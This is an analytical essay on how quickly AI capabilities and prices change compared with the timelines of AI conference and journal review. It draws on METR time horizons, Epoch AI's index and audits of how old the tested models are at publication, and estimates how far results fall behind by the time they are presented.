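A single score for general ability can hide large differences between fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index. Its mathematics results were those expected of a model scoring 170, but its software engineering results matched a model scoring 164 and were behind those of Claude Fable 5.1. This six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the current rate.

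Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the speed-up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. A pair of straight lines fitted best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

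WeirdML may show no acceleration for two reasons. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Its data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the same rate of change may not apply to studies of, say, legal advice or psychotherapy.

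High scores on the index do not guarantee useful work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do at work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The falling price of a given score

A model can also make older results obsolete by being cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that this price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months.

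Their most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, this cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of roughly 100-fold a year, which is far from typical. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics.

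The price also falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. A study of what the best models cost to use is therefore likely to go out of date faster than a study of what older abilities cost.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the annual fall in prices at 5- to 10-fold, and the earlier estimates it reviews range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have made large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline, in which case costs have fallen less than prices. Still, the decline is clear and has continued. Artificial Analysis'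 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score for about 15% of the cost per task.

Falling prices affect even research that isn't about cost. Researchers often test a small model because the best one is too expensive to run thousands of times. A year later, the same budget may be enough to run a model as good as the earlier best one, so they would no longer have that reason to test a weaker model.

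### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is harder to justify than the order of the models, because the size of the gap between two models depends on the S-shaped function that Epoch AI chose to convert scores into capability. A different function could fit the scores about as well and keep almost the same order, but space the models differently.

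METR's unit has the opposite difficulty. Minutes are real quantities, and two hours is twice as long as one, but ability is probably not proportional to the time horizon. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, to Opus 4.6, with one of about 12, would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. On the ECI, the same step is five points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms of the horizons avoids this implausible result, but the logarithms rise in a fairly straight line, so the change of axis turns exponential growth into steady growth.

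We can't determine from the data which axis measures ability itself. Exam scores have the same problem. A student who gets six answers out of ten right has probably understood more than one who gets four, but we can't conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

The 2024 speed-up could also be an artefact of the benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If the newer tests also separate models more sharply, the ECI could start rising faster even if ability grew at an unchanged rate. METR's suite may have a similar flaw, because its shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longer ones. The ECI and METR's horizons both began growing faster in 2024, but their agreement is weaker confirmation of a real speed-up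 because they may share this flaw.

The objection matters much less when models are only being ranked. A ranking is enough to show that a better model came out while a paper was under review, and the various measures mostly rank models in the same order. The objection also applies only partly to the price of reaching a given score, because dollars are equal units, though that price still depends on the benchmark.

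Claims about acceleration are the most vulnerable to differences between indexes. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, and METR's estimate of the trend was higher than the company's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The two companies may really be progressing differently, but without a common scale of equal units, outsiders can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the indexes.

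## How long papers take from submission to presentation

Review cycles are much easier to measure than AI progress because conferences publish their dates in advance. At six of the main AI conferences, the paper deadline is five to seven months before the opening day. Organisers and reviewers take half to two-thirds of that time to reach a decision, and accepted papers spend the rest waiting for the event. A rejection typically delays presentation by about four months.

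### One paper at NeurIPS 2026

If a team submits a paper to NeurIPS on the deadline of 6 May 2026, reviewing starts 23 days later. In the meantime, reviewers say which papers they would like to read and the organisers match papers to reviewers. Reviewers then have from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Some miss the deadline, so the schedule includes an emergency week in July to get the missing reviews. After that, the area chair has nine days to write a first meta-review, which sums up the reviews.

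The authors see the reviews on 22 July, day 77. They have until 3 August to respond, and from 27 July they can discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair. NeurIPS lets them report new results in their responses but not upload a revised paper. If a better model came out in June, the authors can test it and tell the reviewers what they found, but the reviewers still judge the paper as submitted in May.

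The reviewers and the area chair continue without the authors until 10 August, and the area chair writes a final meta-review by 17 August, day 103. The decision on the 2026 paper comes more than five weeks later, on 24 September, day 141. The program chairs, who run the selection, need some of this time because area chairs apply different standards. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes how the previous year's chairs looked for agreement between area chairs and senior area chairs when reviewers disagreed, and checked many unusual cases by hand.

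If NeurIPS accepts the paper, its authors wait the remaining 73 days for the conference, which opens on 6 December, day 214. They say whether they would rather present in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris, and submit the final version by 6 November. The final version is their first chance in six months to change the paper. They could add results from a newer model, but the reviewers have finished by then and are unlikely to check them. The authors also need time to arrange travel, because NeurIPS can revoke the paper's acceptance if none of them registers and presents it in person.

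Review therefore takes 141 days, or about two-thirds of the cycle. Much of that time is spent waiting, since the main period for reading papers and writing reviews lasts only four weeks.

### Other conferences and journals

The table compares NeurIPS with the latest editions of five other conferences. CVPR is the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, AAAI covers AI in general, and ACL (2026) is the yearly meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Figures from the third column onward are in days, counted from the paper deadline except in the last column.

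| Conference | Paper deadline | Authors see reviews | Decision | Opening day | Decision to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 77 | 141 | 214 | 73 |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 55 | 92 | 159 | 67 |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 48 | 120 | 211 | 91 |
| CVPR 2026 | 13 November 2025 | 70 | 99 | 202 | 103 |
| AAAI-27 | 28 July 2026 | 58 | 125 | 203 | 78 |
| ACL 2026 | 5 January 2026 | 64 | 89 | 178 | 89 |

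Some entries differ slightly from the others. For ICML, day 55 is when authors could start to respond. AAAI reviews papers in two phases, and day 58 is when it announced the first-phase rejections. ICLR planned its decisions for day 120, and its opening day comes from *ICLR 2026*, an announcement by ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a participating research institute.

ICML has the shortest time from deadline to opening, although its reviewers get about as long as those at NeurIPS. According to ICML's instructions for area chairs, reviewing ran from 12 February to 12 March, also four weeks. Reviewing began eight days sooner after the deadline than at NeurIPS, and the later stages were shorter too. The largest difference was in the time between the last meta-reviews and the decisions, which was 17 days at ICML and 38 at NeurIPS. A conference can therefore save weeks without giving reviewers less time,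 though the program chairs then have less time to check doubtful cases.

The length of the cycle depends more on the end date chosen than on the conference. Counting to the decision instead of the opening day shortens the cycle by at least 67 days at every conference in the table, while the fastest and slowest conferences differ by only 55 days. Chen and colleagues compared AI progress with a cycle of nearly seven months, which fits NeurIPS and ICLR well but is about a month and a half too long for ICML.

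Machine learning journals have no deadlines, but authors don't know when a decision will come. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* appears to number papers by year of submission, so 24-1538 would be from 2024. This year's journal track at NeurIPS includes 15 papers with such numbers, from the journal's 2025 and 2026 volumes. If the numbers do show the submission year, one paper came out the year it was submitted, eight the next year, and six the year after that. Those six took more than a year, longer than any conference cycle in the table. The other nine are harder to place, since a paper that came out the next year may have taken anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years. Papers chosen for a conference may also be unusual, so this gives only a rough idea of journal times.

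### The time before the deadline

Conference calendars start at submission, after the authors have run their experiments and written the paper. If this takes three months, the first results are about 300 days old when NeurIPS opens.

A team may also finish at the wrong time of year. The deadlines of the three biggest machine learning conferences run from ICML in January 2026 to NeurIPS in May, ICLR in September and ICML again in January 2027, with gaps of 98, 142 and 119 days. If a team finishes on a random day, its average wait for the next deadline is

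(98² + 142² + 119²) / (2 × 359) ≈ 61 days.

This is more than half the average gap because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Adding AAAI's July deadline cuts the average to about 48 days. But most teams plan their work around a deadline, so they probably lose less time than this. A team with weeks to spare can also use them to test another model.

NeurIPS generally won't reject a 2026 submission because of a comparison with a paper that appeared online after 1 March, about two months before the submission deadline. AAAI has a similar two-month rule. NeurIPS still expects authors to cite such papers and compare results with them where feasible. These rules apply to competing papers rather than new models, but they reflect the fact that a submission can't cover the latest work even on the day it is sent in.

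### What a rejection adds

These conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, or 24.5%. CVPR (2026) accepted 4,089 of 16,092, or 25.4%, and ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. ICLR's total includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew. It accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. Papers that stay in review until the decision are therefore accepted more often than the overall rate suggests, probably in part because authors with bad reviews withdraw.

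Authors can't save time by submitting a paper to several conferences at once. NeurIPS and AAAI both forbid authors to submit the same work to another conference or journal during their review, although they allow submissions to workshops that don't formally publish papers.

The time lost in a failed attempt, F, runs from one paper deadline to the next one the authors can meet. ICML announced its 2026 decisions on 30 April, six days before the NeurIPS deadline, so a paper rejected by ICML and resubmitted to NeurIPS lost 98 days. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, a day before the ICLR 2027 paper deadline, so F is 142 days for a paper resubmitted to ICLR. But ICLR required an abstract by 18 September, before authors had heard from NeurIPS. For a paper that misses ICLR and waits for ICML in January 2027, F is 261 days.

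A simple model shows how these losses add up. Let a be the chance that a conference accepts the paper, and suppose it is the same at every attempt. Let W be the expected extra wait, compared with a paper that gets in the first time. With probability a, there is no extra wait. With probability 1 − a, the authors lose F days and are back where they started, with an expected wait of W still ahead of them. So

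W = (1 − a)(F + W), which gives W = F(1 − a)/a.

The three gaps between the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR deadlines average 120 days. If each rejection delays a paper by 120 days and each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, a paper is rejected three times on average before it is accepted, which adds 120 × 0.75/0.25 = 360 days. A successful submission to NeurIPS takes another 214 days, so the average time from first submission to presentation is 574 days, or about 19 months.

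For most papers in this model, the extra wait is shorter than the average. About 58% are accepted by their third attempt, after 240 extra days or less. But about 18% have still not been accepted after six attempts, which take two years, and these papers raise the average.

The model overestimates the wait for strong papers because it gives every paper the same chance of acceptance on every attempt. An acceptance rate of 25% is an average over papers of very different quality. Suppose that a fifth of submissions have a 65% chance each time and the rest have a 15% chance. The conference still accepts 25% overall, but the expected extra wait is about 65 days for the strong papers and 680 days for the others. If nobody ever gives up, the average for accepted papers is still 360 days.

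In its explanation of the rules for 2027, ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on its list of reviewers. Even among papers that went to full review, it accepted these submissions at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

Treating attempts as independent is more reasonable for borderline papers, because their acceptance depends more on which reviewers they get. ICML warns that noisy review scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. The odds of acceptance can also change between attempts, since a paper may improve if its authors follow the reviewers' advice or, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, lose its novelty.

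A rejection delays a paper but doesn't necessarily make its evidence older, because authors can repeat their experiments on a newer model before each submission. If they resubmit the old results after one rejection and then go through a NeurIPS cycle, the evidence is about 330 days old at the conference, not counting the work before the first deadline.

### More submissions on much the same schedule

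Submissions have grown very quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and CVPR's submissions have more than doubled in five years. ICLR's rose by 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to ICLR's fact sheet.

There is little sign that this growth has lengthened the review cycle. Organisers can't easily add time when the date of the event is fixed. The NeurIPS chairs said they couldn't let authors answer every new objection from an area chair, because this would take extra weeks and "derail conference planning". Conferences have mostly recruited more people instead. ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs, from 823 in 2025 to 1,634 in 2026, but its reviewers increased by 18%, much less than its submissions did. NeurIPS had to appoint more first-time area chairs in 2025, and the conference's chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale makes reviews noisier.

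ICLR 2026 also kept close to its schedule despite a serious disruption. During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the papers. ICLR then received reports of threats and attempted collusion. It reset the scores, assigned new area chairs to every submission and substantially extended the time for meta-reviews. ICLR had planned to release decisions on 22 January and seems to have done so only three days late. AIScholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*, a third-party listing, gives the date as 25 January. Even that short delay could matter to authors, because ICML's abstract deadline was 23 January.

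ICLR plans to announce its decisions for 2027 on day 82 instead of day 120. To limit the reviewing load, it allows each author at most 20 papers, and only one of those may have no author qualified to review. ICML 2027, by contrast, will open on day 190, 31 days later than in 2026. Of those extra days, 22 come after the decision, which suggests that the main cause of the delay is the date of the event rather than slower reviewing.

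ICLR's earlier decisions will reduce the time lost by a rejected paper only from 126 days to 119, because the authors still have to wait for ICML's deadline. They will have 37 days to revise the paper instead of six, which may be enough to test a newer model.

Growth in submissions may affect the total wait more through the acceptance rate than through the calendar. ICLR's rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. In the simple model with F at 120 days, this raises the expected extra wait by roughly two months, from about 255 days to about 320. That is more than any change in the latest calendars, but it may not apply to good papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of the submissions without a qualified reviewer before they reached full review, and says that many in this group clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content. If such papers account for most of the growth, the overall rate can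 fall while a strong paper's chances stay about the same.

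## How many doublings fit into a review cycle

The NeurIPS 2026 paper deadline falls 214 days before the conference opens. In that time, the length of tasks that AI agents can manage doubles almost twice at METR's latest rate, and slightly more than once at its long-run rate.

If a cycle lasts L days and the doubling time is d days, L/d doublings fit into the cycle. Task length then grows by a factor of

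G = 2^(L/d).

The two speeds are equal when d = L, which gives G = 2. The comparison by Chen and colleagues in 2025 was close to this point.

Passing break-even makes little difference to a paper, since a cycle of 0.9 doublings gives a factor of 1.9 and one of 1.1 doublings gives 2.1. The formula is more useful for working out how short a cycle would have to be. To keep growth below a chosen factor G, the cycle must be shorter than d × log₂ G, where d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a conference would have to open within 110 days of its deadline to keep growth below twofold, and within 64 days to keep it below 50%. All six conferences compared earlier take much longer than that, and the shortest cycle, ICML's, is 159 days. At the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, ICML and ACL open before task length has doubled and the other four open after.

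### Growth factors for actual calendars

The table gives G for several periods. The first two doubling times are METR's January estimates for models since 2019 and since 2023, and the third is the November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Days | d = 196.5 days | d = 130.8 days | d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, deadline to opening | 214 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| NeurIPS 2026, deadline to decision | 141 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
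| ICML 2026, deadline to opening | 159 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| ICML 2026, deadline to decision | 92 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| NeurIPS 2026 workshop | 104 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ICML deadline to NeurIPS opening, after one rejection | 312 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

After the main conference, NeurIPS holds workshops, which are smaller meetings on single topics. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the submission date for workshop papers, and the first workshops take place on 11 December. This is the only route to presentation in the table that takes less time than the shortest doubling time.

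At the fastest rate, task length grows 2.4-fold while NeurIPS reviews a paper and another 1.6-fold during the 73 days between acceptance and the conference. These factors multiply to give 3.9-fold growth in total. Instant review alone would not solve the problem, because task length would still grow 1.6-fold before the conference.

A rejection makes a bigger difference than the choice between NeurIPS and ICML. If ICML rejects a paper and its authors send the same results to NeurIPS, the factor at the fastest doubling rate rises from 3.9 to 7.2. Repeating the tests on the newest model before resubmitting brings the factor back to 3.9.

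The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the calendar. The 95% interval for the estimate since 2023 gives a NeurIPS factor of 2.5 to 4.0, and METR's shortest January estimate, 88.6 days for models since 2024, gives 5.3. A 10% error in the November estimate, slightly larger than any change in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, would move the NeurIPS factor to between 3.4 and 4.5. The same error has a larger effect over longer periods, giving a range of 6 to 9 over the 312 days with a rejection.

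### From task length to test scores

A factor of 3.9 in task length does not mean the newer model is 3.9 times as able, because no measure of AI ability has equal units, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A more practical comparison is how much a test score would change, which METR's logistic curve can estimate for software tasks.

To use the curve, we need to know how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The odds of success are 1 at the first length and 4 at the second. On METR's curve, the odds are (h/t)^β for a task of length t, so

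β = log 4 / log(137/25) ≈ 0.81.

Suppose a team tests the best model on tasks at its 50% horizon and submits the paper that day. After 214 days at the fastest rate, the best model's horizon is 3.9 times as long. If β has stayed the same, the odds of success on those tasks have risen from 1 to 3.9^0.81, or about 3, which is a success rate of 75%. At the long-run rate, the success rate reaches 65%.

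The same multiplication works for other starting scores. The odds double every d/β days, which is about four and a half months at the fastest rate. The table assumes that the tasks in a test are all about the same length.

| Score at submission | After 214 days, d = 196.5 days | After 214 days, d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 88% | 92% |
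| 95% | 97% | 98% |

By the time of the conference, a reported score of 25% or 50% can therefore be about 25 points below the best model's. A reported score of 95% will be about three points below, but that gap still means the best model makes roughly two-thirds fewer errors.

These percentages are averages over tasks, and a model always passes or always fails some of them, so a rise from 50% to 75% would probably include tasks that went from certain failure to certain success. Some of the particular failures a paper examines could therefore disappear completely while others remain unchanged.

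### How much depends on the curve

The 95% intervals for GPT-5's horizons are wide, at 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. But the calculation uses only the ratio between the two horizons, so an error that lengthens both by the same percentage doesn't affect the result. The success rate after 214 days is 79% if the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, and 74% if it is six times as long. Kwa and colleagues found that most models' ratios were between four and six.

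Some newer models have shallower curves. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That tenfold gap means β is only about 0.6, so the success rate would rise from 50% to 69% instead of 75%. However, Barry showed that a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened that curve.

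Barry also compared ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A version with a single β for all models predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. This supports keeping β fixed while the horizon grows. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this version imply a β of 0.84, which puts the success rate after 214 days at 76%, almost the same as in the GPT-5 example.

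Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the formula exaggerates the rise in success rates while a model's horizon is in that range. This doesn't affect the GPT-5 example, whose tasks take more than two hours.

### A comparison with OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks from its staff without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the success rates for March and October, a gap about as long as the NeurIPS cycle. The rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

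With β at 0.81, the formula predicts 47% and 31% at the fastest rate, and 36% and 22% at the long-run rate. The actual figures are much closer to the fastest-rate predictions, and on the longer tasks the agents improved even more than predicted.

Some of this agreement may be luck. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, and that would raise the success rate even without a better model.

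Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October seems to conflict with these gains. The ratios in the same analysis imply that this horizon was only about 12 minutes in September. The two findings are compatible if most of the improvement on long tasks came before June, or if agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. In the second case, the curve became flatter, whereas the formula assumes that the whole curve moves towards longer tasks. A study of whether agents can do a long task at all would then go out of date faster than a study of whether they can do a short one reliably.

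### Models improve in steps

The formula describes smooth growth, but the best available model stays the same until a better one comes out. The growth in a particular review cycle therefore depends on which models are released during it.

Suppose one team submitted a paper on 1 August 2025 and another on 15 August, each to a conference 214 days later. On 1 August, o3 had the longest time horizon of the models METR later retested, at 121 minutes. GPT-5 came out the following week with a horizon of 214 minutes. By the time of both conferences, in March 2026, the longest was Opus 4.6's, at 12 hours. The longest horizon grew about sixfold during the first team's cycle but only about 3.4-fold during the second's, although the teams submitted just two weeks apart. These factors are approximate because METR corrected its curve-fitting between the measurements, and the confidence interval for Opus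 4.6 alone is wide enough to change both severalfold.

A single jump can also mislead forecasters. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, when the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20. Cotra soon decided this was too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had jumped to about 12 hours in February, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But in November METR put public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, not far above 24. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but the February jump was probably a poor guide to the rest of the year.

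### Tests before the deadline

The table counts growth from the deadline, as if each paper had tested a frontier model released that day. Few teams could manage this, because they also have to analyse the results and write the paper. In the example at the start, the model was 94 days old at the NeurIPS deadline. If it was the best model at its release, those 94 days multiply the growth factor by 1.8, so task length has grown about sevenfold between the model's release and the conference's opening day. The 94 days add nearly as much growth as a rejection does. If the model was already well behind the best one at its release, the gap on opening day is even larger.

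Authors can also shorten the period by adding results from the newest model to the final version. Only 30 days then remain before the conference opens, so the factor for those results falls to 1.2.

### Rates for other subjects

The growth factors in the table apply to software tasks, and a researcher can't use them to predict how much better AI will be at diagnosing patients or drafting contracts. In METR's 2025 comparison of fields, the fastest doubling time gives a growth factor of 7 over 214 days, and the slowest gives 1.3. None of the benchmarks in that comparison measured medical or legal work.

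METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. A shorter horizon does not by itself change G, because the formula uses only the doubling time. But the doubling time may differ too, because the speed-up Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics.

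Even among technical benchmarks, scores rise by different amounts over a review cycle. If Epoch AI's general index keeps rising at its current rate, a score of 50% would rise in 214 days by about 16 percentage points on WeirdML and about 35 on ARC-AGI.

Researchers in another field can estimate a rate from their own test by running it on models released at different times. Suppose the best model of one year scores 40% on a set of legal questions and the best model of the next year scores 60%. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 0.67 to 1.5, so they double about every ten months. If this continues, the best model will score about 71% after another 214 days, and a paper reporting the 60% would be about 11 points behind when its authors present it at NeurIPS. This estimate uses only two models, so an unusually strong release in either year could change it a lot.

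## How old the tested models are when studies appear

By the time a study is published, the models it tested are usually much older than seven months, the length of a NeurIPS cycle. Gabashvili found that the newest model in a typical comparison of language models was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the comparison was published. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 20-fold at METR's latest rate, and about fivefold even at the long-run rate. During a NeurIPS cycle, it grows 3.9-fold at the latest rate.

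Most of the papers in the 2026 audits come from medicine and appeared in journals, so conference calendars can't explain why the models they tested were old. Slow journals can't explain most of their age either, because the models were usually old by the time the journals received the papers.

### Model age since 2023

Gabashvili's sample contains 1,845 publications from between 2023 and 28 November 2026, each comparing language models with one another or with a standard such as human performance. The sample includes 1,622 journal articles, 143 preprints, 77 conference papers and three book chapters. About three-quarters of the publications are about health.

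| Year | Publications | Median model age (days) | 90th percentile (days) | Model at least a year old | Successor already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 365 | 16% | 69% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 654 | 76% | 90% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 996 | 66% | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 | 1,295 | 69% | 97% |

The 90th percentile is the age that only a tenth of the papers exceed. The last column leaves out 36 papers for which Gabashvili could not identify a successor with a release date.

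The median age doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this does not mean that research slowed down. Researchers in 2023 had no old chat models to test. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it was at most 396 days old in any 2023 paper. Leaving out all models from before 2023 doesn't remove this limit, since the remaining models had even less time to age.

Since 2024, the median age has stayed at around a year and a half, while the age of the oldest tenth has risen by almost a year each year. A 1,295-day-old model in a paper from mid-2026 dates from about the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was new. Some researchers therefore seem to have kept publishing results from the first generation of chat models while most moved to newer ones.

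Gabashvili also changed how papers were found. Nearly all of those from 2023 and 2024 come from four existing systematic reviews, but only eight of the 732 from 2026 do. The rest come from new searches, which covered more subjects. Differences between the early and late years could therefore partly reflect this change. It doesn't explain the recent plateau, because the median for papers from the new searches alone was similar in 2025 (537 days) and 2026 (523 days).

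Between those two years, the share of papers that tested an overtaken model rose from 92% to 97%, even though the models' median age fell slightly. This would be expected if developers are replacing their models more quickly. A delay of a year and a half may now leave a paper several releases behind, rather than one as in the past.

Scientists also seem to move on from newer models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. The number of papers using a model each year typically rises, peaks and then falls. The peak came about four years after release for models from 2019, and 18 months after release for models from 2023. On average, the time from release to peak fell by 27% with each later release year. A paper that appears 474 days after a model's release is therefore about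 a third of the way to the peak for a 2019 model, but close to the peak for a 2023 model.

The data may exaggerate this trend. They end in 2025, so they could not show a 2023 model peaking much more than two years after its release, and Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. The trend still appeared in checks that required each model to have a minimum age.

A model that newer ones have surpassed is usually still available when a paper about it comes out. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the models named in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. The developer had withdrawn the model before the paper appeared in only 2.9% of the mentions. The share was much higher for some models. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic withdrew it in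 October 2025, 16 months after its release.

### Before and after the journal receives a paper

Gabashvili had usable dates for only about a third of the journal articles (545) to split model age into the time before and after the journal received the manuscript. In these articles, the median model age at receipt was 299 days, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. The time before receipt was longer than the time after it in 77% of them.

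Of the 538 articles with usable dates and an identifiable successor to the tested model, 494 appeared after the successor's release. In 398 of these (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share published after the successor's release would have fallen from 92% to 74%.

In the articles with the oldest models, most of the extra model age built up before submission. Gabashvili compared the oldest and youngest quarters of each year's articles, ranked by model age at publication. When journals received the articles, the median model age was 719 days in the oldest quarter and 110 days in the youngest. Journals also took longer to publish the oldest quarter, with a median of 169 days against 79. The average model age at publication differed by 719 days between the two groups, of which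 606 days (84%) were already present at receipt and 113 days came from the longer journal time.

Measuring from the receipt date gives only a minimum for the delay due to journals, because it is the date the manuscript reached the journal that finally published it. If another journal had rejected the manuscript first, that journal's review counts as time before submission. Suppose an article's model was 299 days old at receipt and the journal then took 137 days. The final journal accounts for 31% of the model's age at publication. If an earlier journal had spent 137 of those 299 days on the manuscript before rejecting it, the two journals together account for 63%. Many rejections are much quicker than that, and nobody knows how many of the 545 articles had been rejected elsewhere first.

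Authors seldom seem to make up for the delay by testing models released during review. Only 11 of the 556 articles with a receipt date tested a model released after the journal received the manuscript, and some of those 11 may have wrong dates. The count doesn't include authors who, during review, added a model that was already out when they submitted.

### Preprints and newer models

Preprints test newer models than journal articles do. In Gabashvili's sample, the median model age was 218 days for preprints and 505 days for journal articles. Much of this difference is expected, since a preprint doesn't have to wait for a journal. But the preprints also tested newer models than manuscripts that journals had only just received.

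| Year of receipt or posting | Median age at journal receipt (days) | Median age at preprint posting (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 179 | 142 |
| 2024 | 403 | 226 |
| 2025 | 413 | 307 |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 302 | 228 |

The apparent fall in model age for journals in 2026 may not last. The sample includes articles that journals received in 2026 only if they appeared by 28 November, so the slower ones are missing. Articles that tested older models tended to spend longer at the journal, so the missing articles probably tested older models than those already published.

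After adjusting for the year and for how the papers were found, Gabashvili estimated that models were 109 days younger in preprints than in newly received manuscripts, with a 95% interval of 66 to 152 days. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a larger analysis that also adjusted for the model tested. This is weak evidence against the difference, because testing a newer model is one of the main ways a paper can have a lower model age, and holding both the model and the year fixed leaves little difference to find.

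In a smaller audit of 40 publications, Iacono found a median model age of 395 days in 25 journal articles and 56 days in 14 preprints. The publications were hand-picked, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction matches the larger sample.

The preprints and the journal articles are mostly different studies by different people, so posting a given paper as a preprint would not necessarily reduce the age of its tested models by 109 days. Researchers who post preprints may work faster or follow new releases more closely. Some journal manuscripts had probably also spent months at other journals before the recorded receipt date, which would make their models older even if their authors worked the same way.

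### The medical literature

Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), in *Publishing at the speed of a moving target*, analysed 5,343 medical papers that name a specific generative AI model. Gabashvili reports that they found a median model age of 14.2 months and that newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The 1,426 health publications in Gabashvili's own sample also have a median of 14.2 months. The two samples may share many papers, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it suggests that the figure doesn't depend much on how the papers were collected.

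Medicine has a reputation for slow research, but the health publications had a lower median model age than the whole sample, so the median for the other subjects was higher.

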